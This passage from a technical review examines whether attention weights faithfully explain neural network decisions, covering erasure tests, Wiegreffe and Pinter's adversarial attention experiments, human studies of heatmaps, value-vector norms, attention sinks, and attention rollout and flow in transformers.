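Yet removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of documents. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these networks typically weigh ten sentences or fewer. Even when the top sentence's weight exceeded that of a randomly chosen one by 0.4, removing either one often had almost the same effect. The difference in effect grew only when one weight was much larger than the rest. The formula above may explain part of this, because α/(1 − α) is 1 for a weight of 0.5 but 9 for a weight of 0.9.

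### Removing weights in order

A good ranking should put the items that the decision depends on at the top. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items from the top of a ranking until the label flipped, and recorded the fraction removed. Ideally they would have compared the result with the smallest set that flips the label, but finding that set means trying every combination. A review of 16 sentences has about 65,000 combinations, and one of 395 words has more than 10¹¹⁸.

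Instead, they compared four orderings:

- by attention weight, largest first;
- at random;
- by gradient, meaning how fast the probability of the predicted label rises as an item's attention weight increases;
- by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

None of these orderings is sure to find the smallest set. But if another ordering often flips the label with fewer removals, the attention weights do not rank the decisive items first. In the restaurant review, the gradients are 0.09 for the sentence about Tuesday, 0.67 for the one about the food and −0.44 for the one about the service. The gradient ordering removes the food sentence first and flips the label with that one removal, while the attention ordering needs two.

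In the real networks with encoders, removing attention weights from largest to smallest often flipped the label sooner than removing them in random order, but in many cases it took far more removals than ordering them by gradient. For 10 of the 16 models, the gradient ordering needed fewer removals than the attention ordering in more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents on which the gradient ordering was faster outnumbered those on which the attention ordering was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often took a few removals fewer than ordering by the gradient alone.

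In 14 of the 24 models, removing the gradient's top item flipped fewer labels than removing attention's. The gradient's advantage over attention must therefore come from documents that need several removals. The product's top item, by contrast, flipped more labels than attention's in all 24 models.

Under all the orderings, many items often had to be removed before the label changed. In some models the median fraction was at or near 1, so half of the labels did not change until almost nothing was left. Serrano and Smith were especially struck by this in the flat networks, where the explanation might have to include hundreds of words, most with tiny weights. When removing even the last item did not flip the label, they replaced the attention layer's output with a vector of zeros and excluded documents whose label still did not change. A flip at that point should be interpreted with some caution,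 because it shows only that the document's label differs from the one the network gives to an empty input.

### How the encoder changes the result

The next table gives the percentage of documents whose label flipped when Serrano and Smith removed the largest weight.

| Data | HAN, recurrent | HAN, convolutional | HAN, no encoder | FLAN, recurrent | FLAN, convolutional | FLAN, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
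| Yahoo | 9.2 | 4.5 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| IMDB | 14.4 | 18.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 17.5 | 39.6 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
| Yelp | 10.4 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 8.3 | 12.9 | 15.5 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, removing a single weight flipped more labels without an encoder than with a recurrent one. The group test showed a similar pattern, with flips coming much sooner in flat networks with convolutional encoders than in those with recurrent encoders, and sooner still in those without an encoder. In networks without an encoder, ordering by attention did about as well as ordering by gradient or better, though ordering by the product of the two was still often the most efficient.

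Serrano and Smith attribute this to the mixing of information, which also weakened the link in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM. In the formula, mixing would bring the scores closer to the total, so no single removal would matter much. But networks without an encoder are also less accurate, and their decisions change more easily. On Amazon reviews, removing a random sentence flipped 20% of the labels in the HAN without an encoder, compared with 5% in the recurrent HAN. Some of the faster flips therefore happen because the decisions are fragile, not because attention explains them better.

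Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) used the same rankings in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, but deleted the tokens themselves from the input. In attention order, they had to delete an average of 59% of the tokens to change the label when the encoder was BERT, 56% for an LSTM, 45% for a convolutional encoder and 41% for one that processes each word separately. The product ordering needed 52%, 44%, 27% and 17%. Again, fewer deletions were needed when the encoder mixed less information between tokens.

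But even for separately encoded words, attention did far worse than the gradient alone, which needed only 21%. This conflicts with Serrano and Smith's finding for networks without an encoder. The conflict could arise because Chrysostomou and Aletras used different tasks, or because they included dot-product attention, which needed more deletions than additive attention. It can't arise from deleting words instead of attention weights, because deleting a word from a network without an encoder has the same effect as setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others.

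Attention sometimes passes an erasure test. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) present a model that forecasts irregular measurements, such as a patient's heart rate and laboratory results. They report that attention-erasure tests verified that its explanations are faithful. The model embeds each variable separately before the attention layer, so there is little mixing between variables to weaken the link between an attention weight and its input.

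### Redundant evidence

Redundancy can hide a sentence's importance here, as it can when words are deleted. Serrano and Smith note that a Yahoo Answers question may signal "sports" in several sentences, any one of which would be enough for the right label. Rescaling makes this worse by passing some of the removed weight to the other sentences. If every sentence has a score of 2, the weighted total stays at 2 until no sentences are left, so each one looks dispensable even though the label depends entirely on them.

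Redundancy could well explain why removing a single attention weight so rarely flips a label. But it does not explain why removing weights in gradient order flips labels sooner than removing them in attention order, because both orders are applied to the same documents, with the same redundancy.

The redundancy also comes partly from the network rather than the text. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the group test on the same texts with an ordinary LSTM and the one they had trained with a penalty for similar hidden states. On several datasets, removing weights in order of attention changed the label much sooner in the modified network. The result also depends on the task. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM's decision changed early, because its attention was on the words of the answer.

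A fairer complaint about the comparison is that the gradient can be negative, so it separates items that support the label from items that count against it, whereas an attention weight is never negative. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better if "important" meant pushing the output towards any label, not just the predicted one. But people usually read a heatmap as showing why the classifier chose its label, and the comparison is reasonable for that purpose.

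Serrano and Smith conclude that attention noisily predicts importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. The success of ranking items by gradient times attention weight supports both parts of this conclusion. With two labels, that product is proportional to αᵢsᵢ, the item's exact contribution to the total. The attention weight αᵢ is informative because it is one factor in this contribution, but an attention heatmap leaves out the other factor, sᵢ.

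### Beyond single-text classification

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, repeated the single-weight test on other tasks. Removing the item with the highest weight had little effect when the network classified a single text, but a substantial effect in translation and in tasks with two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They argue that attention over a single text is only a gate that controls how much of each hidden state passes through, and so does not reflect the reasons for a prediction.

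The contrast between tasks matters, but the design of the networks probably exaggerates it. In the two-text networks of Vashishth and colleagues, the output layer receives only a weighted sum of hidden states from one text. The other text can affect the prediction only through the attention weights, so altering the weights also disrupts the only information the output layer gets about that text.

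Decision flips are also less useful when there are many possible outputs. Serrano and Smith warn that in translation or language modelling almost any removal might change the most probable word, so a flip would be weak evidence of importance. They didn't test the multi-headed dot-product attention of transformers, and they point out that attention in the lower layers of large models may work differently.

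## Wiegreffe and Pinter: four tests of when attention can explain

Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, changed networks' attention weights after training. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates poorly with other measures of importance, but they reject the argument based on changing the weights. They propose four tests that researchers can run on a particular model and task. The tests reflect their three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation: it should be necessary to the network, it should be hard to manipulate, and its weights should remain useful outside the network that produced them.

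### Two objections to altered weights

A trained network's attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network, so the weights can't take arbitrary values. Jain and Wallace's search bypassed this layer and inserted new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this removes the reason for treating attention as an explanation, which is that the network learned to attend to those words. The search also doesn't show that any single network would produce all the alternative weights.

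Their other objection is that an explanation can be good without being the only one. They write that attention provides "an explanation", not "the explanation", and that alternatives are unsurprising in a task with two labels, where the network reduces the whole text to one number. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and therefore 179 attention weights. To preserve the prediction exactly, the weights only have to add up to 1 and give the same total score. These two equations leave 177 dimensions in which the weights can vary, as long as none becomes negative. Alternatives therefore exist, but they need not be very different, as Jain and Wallace's results for patients with diabetes showed.

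### Equal weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter used six of Jain and Wallace's two-label datasets and the same kind of BiLSTM. To find out whether the network needs attention, they trained a version that gives every hidden state the same weight. The table compares the F1 scores of the two versions.

| Texts | Learned attention | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
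| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On the two news datasets, learned attention adds almost nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these datasets cannot settle the debate, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They drop both from the later tests and keep SST as a borderline case. The finding also weakens one of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, the near-zero correlation between attention and gradients, which came from one of these datasets, 20 Newsgroups.

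But the test shows only that some network can do the task nearly as well without learned attention. An encoder trained with equal weights can adapt to them, so the original network may still rely heavily on its learned weights. When *Staying True to Your Word* put equal weights into a diabetes network that had trained with attention, the F1 score fell to 0, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained network reached 0.706.

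### Eight random seeds

A network's parameters start at random values set by a number called the random seed. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same BiLSTM with eight different seeds to see how much attention varies without any attempt to manipulate it.

The weights were surprisingly stable across seeds on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace had easily found very different weights for these patients, which is less impressive if ordinary retraining also produces them.

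If changing the seed changes the highlighted words, a heatmap from one network is a poor guide to what generally distinguishes these patients. The heatmap could still be faithful to that network, because networks with different seeds may use different words. The seed test gives a baseline for judging other differences in attention, but it can't show whether any heatmap is faithful.

### Giving the weights to a simpler network

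For the next test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. It used fixed attention weights from another source during training and testing, rather than learning its own. If the BiLSTM's weights help a network that processes each word without its context, they probably identify words that are informative on their own. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

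| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The BiLSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The simple network performed best with the BiLSTM's weights on all four datasets, though outside diabetes they beat its own weights by less than 0.02. The simple network with the BiLSTM's weights also outperformed a BiLSTM with equal weights, by 0.753 to 0.706 on diabetes. This is good evidence that the BiLSTM's learned weights are not arbitrary.

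The simple network's success with the BiLSTM's attention weights is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful. The BiLSTM processes the whole text before it computes its attention, so the weights can reflect its conclusion. If it labels "the food was superb but the service was slow" as positive, it could put nearly all the weight on "superb". The simple network could then easily predict the same label, even if "superb" was not the reason for the BiLSTM's label.

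A faithful set of weights could also fail the test. In Jain and Wallace's "waste of time" example, the hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste". The simple network would get only the word "was" at that position, so a large weight there would not improve its predictions.

### Training a whole network as an adversary

The last test replaces Jain and Wallace's separate searches with a single new network, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call an adversary. It trains to make the same predictions as the original network while attending to different words. For each text, training minimises

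loss = TVD(pₐ, p_b) − λ · KL(αₐ‖α_b)

where p stands for the predicted probabilities, α for the attention weights, a for the adversary and b for the original network. The total variation distance (TVD) penalises different predictions, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) rewards different attention. The constant λ sets the balance. Reversing the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, for example, gives a KL of 1.16. With λ at 0.0008, this reversal would be worthwhile only if it changed the prediction by less than about 0.001. KL has no upper limit, however, so the reward can become much larger if the adversary puts weight where the original network put almost none.

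The adversary must use one set of parameters for every text, so a real network produces its attention weights. For each dataset, the next table shows the most accurate adversary whose attention differed from the original by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of at least 0.4.

| Texts | λ | F1, original | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
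| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

On IMDB, the adversary was as accurate as the original network, and its predictions differed by an average TVD of only 0.014 despite very different attention. A network trained only to imitate the predictions, with λ at 0, had a TVD of 0.011 and a JSD of 0.043. The large change in attention therefore raised TVD by only about 0.003.

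These results support Jain and Wallace's basic claim that very different attention can go with nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted TVD against JSD as λ increased. On most datasets, small changes in attention didn't noticeably change predictions, though they should have if predictions depended closely on attention. The clearest exception was the diabetes dataset, where small changes in attention did affect predictions, much as Jain and Wallace had found.

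But Jain and Wallace's separate searches found much larger differences in attention for the same change in predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter call these differences a considerable exaggeration. Their example is a film review containing "brilliant and moving performances". The original network, Jain and Wallace's method and the adversary all gave it a positive score above 0.998. Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on a single word, while the adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

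The simple network also mostly performed poorly with the adversaries' weights. Its F1 score was 0.503 on diabetes, 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDB, compared with 0.753, 0.824 and 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights. About half the SST and IMDB texts are positive, so labelling every text positive would score 0.67. With the adversaries' weights, the network did worse than that on SST and only slightly better on IMDB. On diabetes, it did better than with equal weights, which gave a score of 0.404.

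Anaemia was an outlier, with a score of 0.932 for the adversary's weights and 0.931 for the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that nearly two-thirds of these texts have the positive label, and such texts tend to contain a few telling words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversary's attention therefore stayed slightly closer to the original, with a JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. Another likely reason for the anaemia result is that even equal weights score 0.873, which leaves little room for the test to separate useful weights from unhelpful ones.

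For these guide tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter set λ to 0.001, higher than for any adversary in the table. On IMDB, this raised the JSD to 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, so a network can change its attention even more than the table shows and remain accurate. The poor guide scores come from these more extreme adversaries, and the milder ones might have been better guides.

A more basic problem is that the adversary has its own encoder, which may store information at different positions. Its attention weights could then correctly show which hidden states it uses and still be useless to a network that uses the words instead of those states. The guide test can't distinguish this from an unfaithful explanation. It does show that people shouldn't treat the adversary's heatmap and the original as equally informative about the words.

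### Faithful or merely plausible

Whether the adversary disproves attention as an explanation also depends on what two networks with the same predictions have in common, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to this point. Jain and Wallace assume that similar decisions on a text should have similar explanations, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that networks with the same predictions reason in the same way. If the latter assumption is false, the original network and its adversary may reason differently, and each heatmap may be faithful to its own network.

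Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention can explain a decision also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin and Mark Riedl, define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, even if it isn't faithful. People often explain their own past actions this way, without knowing what happened in their brains. By this definition, several explanations can be acceptable, and judging them requires human evaluation, which Jain and Wallace didn't do.

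If an explanation must instead show which words were responsible for the output, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the existence of very different alternatives is a problem. They say their own adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one with an AI system that predicts rain because the god of thunder is angry. An explanation in terms of atmospheric pressure would be more plausible, but if the system relied on mythology, its designers would need to know. An explanation that is only plausible is therefore not enough for finding faults in a classifier.

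Researchers still use the argument that an explanation need not be unique. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites it to support showing attention scores for the sentences of a legal case. The argument answers an objection but doesn't show that a heatmap is a good explanation, so anyone defending a heatmap also needs positive evidence, such as a good result on the guide test.

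Explanations that don't involve attention can also be non-unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they performed a simple logical task. Several circuits, or subsets of the network, could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Strictly requiring uniqueness would therefore rule out many explanations besides those based on attention.

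Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether plausible explanations also tend to be faithful, using three language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They measured plausibility by how much the words highlighted by an explanation overlapped with words people had marked. To measure faithfulness, they kept only the highlighted 20% of the words and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20%. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 for every model, although with about 400 texts per model the study could have missed a weak correlation.

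A problem with their faithfulness measure is that the result depends on whether the other 80% of the words are deleted or replaced. For Llama 3.2 on this task, the words with the most attention beat random words 86% of the time when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the rest, but only 43% when they replaced the rest with words from other texts.

### Human studies of attention maps

Akula and Zhu (2022) make the broadest claim from a human study in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They recruited 180 people from their university's psychology subject pool and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Everyone saw bird images and a neural network's labels for them. Five groups also saw heatmaps, with a different method used for each group. Three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how an image would have to change to get a different label, and the ninth saw none. Participants then predicted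 which images the network would label correctly.

The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. People who saw explanations based on concepts or on changes to the image did significantly better. On a scale from 0 to 9, average usefulness ratings ranged from 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps and from 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

The title goes well beyond this evidence, because the network, VGG-16, has no attention layer, and Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heatmap, including one from LIME. Their results are a reason to doubt that heatmaps help people predict an image classifier's mistakes, but the study did not test attention weights. Bibal and colleagues also cite a warning by Galassi and colleagues that findings about images may not apply to text, because people understand the two differently.

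*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about images. People's predictions of whether the model would be right were correct 56.9% of the time with attention maps and 57.2% without them. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted a relevant part of the image.

Studies of text have produced mixed results. In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) asked employees of a consulting firm to label film texts by sentiment or genre. The texts had words highlighted using DistilBERT's attention, LIME, SHAP (a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the words) or a random generator. In the sentiment task, people took an average of 10.5 seconds with attention and 11.2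 with random highlighting. In one of the two genre tasks, they took 10.9 and 12.3 seconds, and the other showed no significant difference. Attention helped about as much as LIME and SHAP.

The study included only texts the classifier had labelled correctly, so helpful highlighting always supported the correct label. In practice, highlighting that makes a wrong label look convincing could do harm.

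Medical experts found attention less helpful in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025). Five experts each sorted 200 research articles by study type, with help from a transformer called XLNet. They rated the helpfulness of the words highlighted by attention at about 1.6 to 2.6 out of 5, depending on the article type and display. Shaded backgrounds generally scored higher than bars under the words, although bars show the weights more precisely. The experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4. Five experts are too few to support broad conclusions about doctors, but the study shows that the same weights can seem more or less helpful depending on how they are displayed.

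People's preferences can also agree with tests of faithfulness. Mohankumar and colleagues showed 15 computer science graduates heatmaps from an ordinary LSTM and from the one they had trained to have less similar hidden states. On all four datasets, the graduates preferred the modified network's heatmaps, which had done better when the researchers altered the weights. This agreement is not guaranteed, though. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 finding by Pruthi and colleagues that attention maps can mislead people about what a model relies on.

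### How later reviews judged the debate

Bibal and colleagues conclude in their review that researchers still lack a common basis for settling the debate. Many studies cover only one or two tasks, use different networks and word representations, and do not cite relevant work from other areas. Neely and colleagues later rejected correlation with other methods as a test, which casts doubt on even the point on which Jain and Wallace agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter. Bibal and colleagues consider how to measure faithfulness an open question. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) similarly finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

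Bibal and colleagues still see reasons to keep working on attention. The weights are already available, whereas other methods need extra computation, and the dispute has led researchers to design networks whose attention is easier to interpret. They recommend, for example, training attention to match the words that people consider important, which has also improved accuracy in several studies. This should make the heatmaps more plausible, but a model can learn to attend to the expected words while getting its information from elsewhere, so its explanations would need a separate test of faithfulness.

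## BERT: what attention weights leave out in a multi-layer transformer

Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, altered attention weights just before a classifier's output layer. In BERT-base, 144 heads in 12 layers each compute their own weights, and most of their results pass through several more layers before reaching the output. If someone shuffled one head's weights and BERT's prediction stayed the same, the other 143 heads or the residual connections might have supplied the missing information. The unchanged prediction would be weak evidence about whether the weights correctly described that head.

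BERT's attention weights also don't show how large the value vectors are, what the residual connections carry past the heads, or how later layers mix the hidden states again. In long texts, different weights could give the same head output. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers proposed a correction for each of these problems.

### The length of the value vectors

A head's output is a weighted sum, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head at position i as

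yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j and αᵢⱼ is its attention weight. The matrix Wⱽ and the constant bⱽ produce the value vector, and Wᴼ converts it to the size of a hidden state. Kobayashi and colleagues measure ‖αf(x)‖, the length (or norm) of the weighted vector, rather than the weight alone.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a separator token and 0.2 to "dull", and f is (0.3, 0.4) for the separator and (4, −3) for "dull". These vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 5. The separator contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and "dull" contributes one of length 0.2 × 5 = 1. A heatmap would give the separator four times the weight of "dull", although it contributes less than half as much.

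The lengths usually vary less than this. In BERT-base, their standard deviation within a head averaged 22% of the mean, though in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The differences matter most for a few special tokens. BERT's software puts a separator after each of the two passages in an input, and earlier studies had found that separators, the classification token and punctuation marks received a lot of attention. Kobayashi and colleagues used the same 992 Wikipedia texts as Clark and colleagues and found that these tokens generally contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens.

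Among ordinary words, rarer ones tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through their value vectors. In a German-to-English translation model, the norms also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

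A norm still leaves out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may make little use of a long vector. In the earlier example with "nurse" and "doctor", the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length, so a norm-based analysis would give the same numbers for both sentences even though the head's outputs differ.

### From separators to attention sinks

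Changing the attention weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions, so Clark and colleagues had suggested that a head attends to the separator as a "no-op" (no operation) when it has nothing useful to gather. The short value vectors support this interpretation and suggest how the no-op works.

Generative models show a similar pattern, but with the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They wanted chat models to handle endless conversations by storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but this failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out of storage. Xiao and colleagues measured the failure by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

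| Tokens that Llama-2-13B could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the presence of tokens at the start mattered more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax function, which makes the attention weights add up to 1. Even when a head has no relevant information to draw from the text, its attention still has to go somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

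Removing sinks does so much harm, even though they contribute so little to the output, because their weight keeps the other contributions small. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token, whose value vector is (0, 0), and 0.05 each to two words with value vectors of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The output is (0.2, 0.2). Without the first token, softmax raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, and the output becomes (2, 2), ten times as large.

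*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested this by setting the first token's value vector to zero while leaving its key in place, and reports a negligible loss of performance even when this was done in every head. Deleting the whole token and zeroing only its value vector therefore lead to opposite conclusions about its importance. A leave-one-out test that removed the token entirely could make it look essential, but a reader would be wrong to infer that the model needed the word.

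### Why models form sinks

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. The tokens' hidden states would become hard to tell apart if every layer blended them thoroughly. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker the software puts before the text. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the hidden states when this marker was missing than when it was present. But Gemma's training texts normally began with the marker, so removing it may also disturb the model in other ways.

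One Gemma head shows how a sink can work as a default. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it and makes a large change, because the apostrophe has the longest value vector. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the shortest value vector, and changes almost nothing.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first token becomes a sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers process it in much the same way whatever follows. In the models studied, a few entries of its hidden state then grow very large. These entries dominate when the next attention layer rescales the hidden state to compute a key, so the key is nearly the same for every text. Many heads learn queries that match this key, so they attend to the first token. In seven Llama and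 Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary developed such extreme entries when placed first, which again suggests that position matters far more than meaning.

Attention sinks don't require extreme entries, though. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed how the models rescaled hidden states. One change cut the largest entry from 3,818 to 92, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46% to 42%. A different change nearly eliminated the sinks, with little increase in perplexity, by adding a gate that is computed from the current hidden state and can shrink a head's output directly. A head with this gate doesn't need to attend to a useless token in order to do nothing, which fits the no-op explanation well.

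Softmax may not be the whole explanation for attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink to solve a task in which the model should act only at a trigger token. If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights need not add up to 1, and the model can solve the task without a sink. But *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Mamba, a type of language model that has no softmax attention. That result depends on a reconstructed "hidden attention", so it may not be the same phenomenon.

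### Not every sink is empty

Researchers now commonly use short value vectors to identify no-op sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that sink tokens consistently have much smaller value vectors than other tokens. But a token with a short value vector can still contribute substantially if it gets enough attention. In one layer of a robot-control model described in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), the first token gets 78% of the attention and has a value vector of length 0.73. The language tokens together get 11%, with a median length of 6.19. Multiplying attention by length gives a rough contribution of 0.57 for the first token and 0.69 for the language tokens, so the difference in length cancels most of the imbalance in attention.

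Other sinks have value vectors of normal length. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two artificial tasks. When the task was to leave some tokens unchanged, the network learned a sink with a value vector near zero, but when the task was to copy information from one token to all the others, it learned a sink with a value vector of normal length. Both kinds of sink produce the same bright stripe in a picture of the attention weights.

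Fesser and colleagues found both types of sink in DINOv2, an image transformer. Setting the value vector of a no-op sink to zero hardly changed the final representations, but doing the same to a sink that distributes information had a clear effect. Adding gates removed the no-op sinks and increased the number of sinks that distribute information. These experiments used image models, so they don't show how common each type is in language models. But *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that reaches a similar conclusion for models that combine images and text, where the sink seems to hold global information that affects the output. Hiding all special tokens, as exBERT allows, could therefore hide something the model uses.

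### Following attention through the layers

Norms correct the weights of one head, but they don't link a late layer's hidden states to the words of the text. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much of each hidden state in BERT came from the token at its own position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. A token was still the largest contributor to its own position in about 70% of cases after the last layer, and a simple trained mapping could identify the original token 93% of the time. A last-layer weight on "film" is therefore partly connected to the word "film", but most of the information at that position comes from other tokens.

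Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input, called attention rollout and attention flow. Both average the weights over the heads of each layer to get a table A. Because the residual connection adds a token's old vector to what the heads have gathered, they replace A with

Â = ½A + ½I

where I is a table with 1 for each token's weight on itself and 0 elsewhere. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all the layers, with the last layer first: Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁.

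This example uses a network with two layers and a text with two tokens, "dull" and "film". The first number in each cell below is the share from "dull", and the second is the share from "film".

| Token updated | A₁ | Â₁ | A₂ | Â₂ | Rollout, Â₂Â₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.81, 0.19 |
| film | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.46 |

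If the classifier reads the final hidden state at "film", the last layer's weights suggest that "film" matters more, by 0.60 to 0.40. But the first layer has already moved information from "dull" to the position of "film". Rollout adds up both routes from "dull":

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54

It therefore ranks "dull" above "film".

Attention flow treats the entries of Â as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between the final position and each input token. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. The two routes from "dull" have limits of 0.20 and 0.45, which add up to 0.65. Those from "film" have limits of 0.10 and 0.55, which also add up to 0.65, so flow ranks the two words equally. In larger networks, routes can share a pipe and its capacity, so one can't simply add up their limits. Flow tends to spread importance over a group of tokens, while rollout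 gives sharper distinctions. Flow is also much slower. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 16.

### How well rollout and flow match other measures

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". They measured each token's effect on the prediction by replacing it with an "unknown" token, and also calculated gradients. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

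| Scores for the classification token, last layer | With erasure | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Both methods do considerably better than the last layer's weights, but the first layer's weights alone had correlations of 0.69 and 0.53, about as high as rollout's. At that stage each vector still represents a single word, so there is little mixing to correct for.

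The results were much worse for DistilBERT when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the three methods would have been a good substitute for gradients. The test used only 100 texts, but it is closer to practical use than the verb task.

Rollout and flow still ignore the value vectors, so they count an attention sink as an important source even when its value vector is close to zero. They also omit the feed-forward networks, treat all heads in a layer as equally important, and assume that the residual connection and the heads always contribute half each. They cannot show that a word counted against a label. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, rollout gives the same scores whichever label the model predicts.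 For "the food was superb but the service was slow", it would produce the same heatmap for a positive label as for a negative one.

### Rollout in generative models

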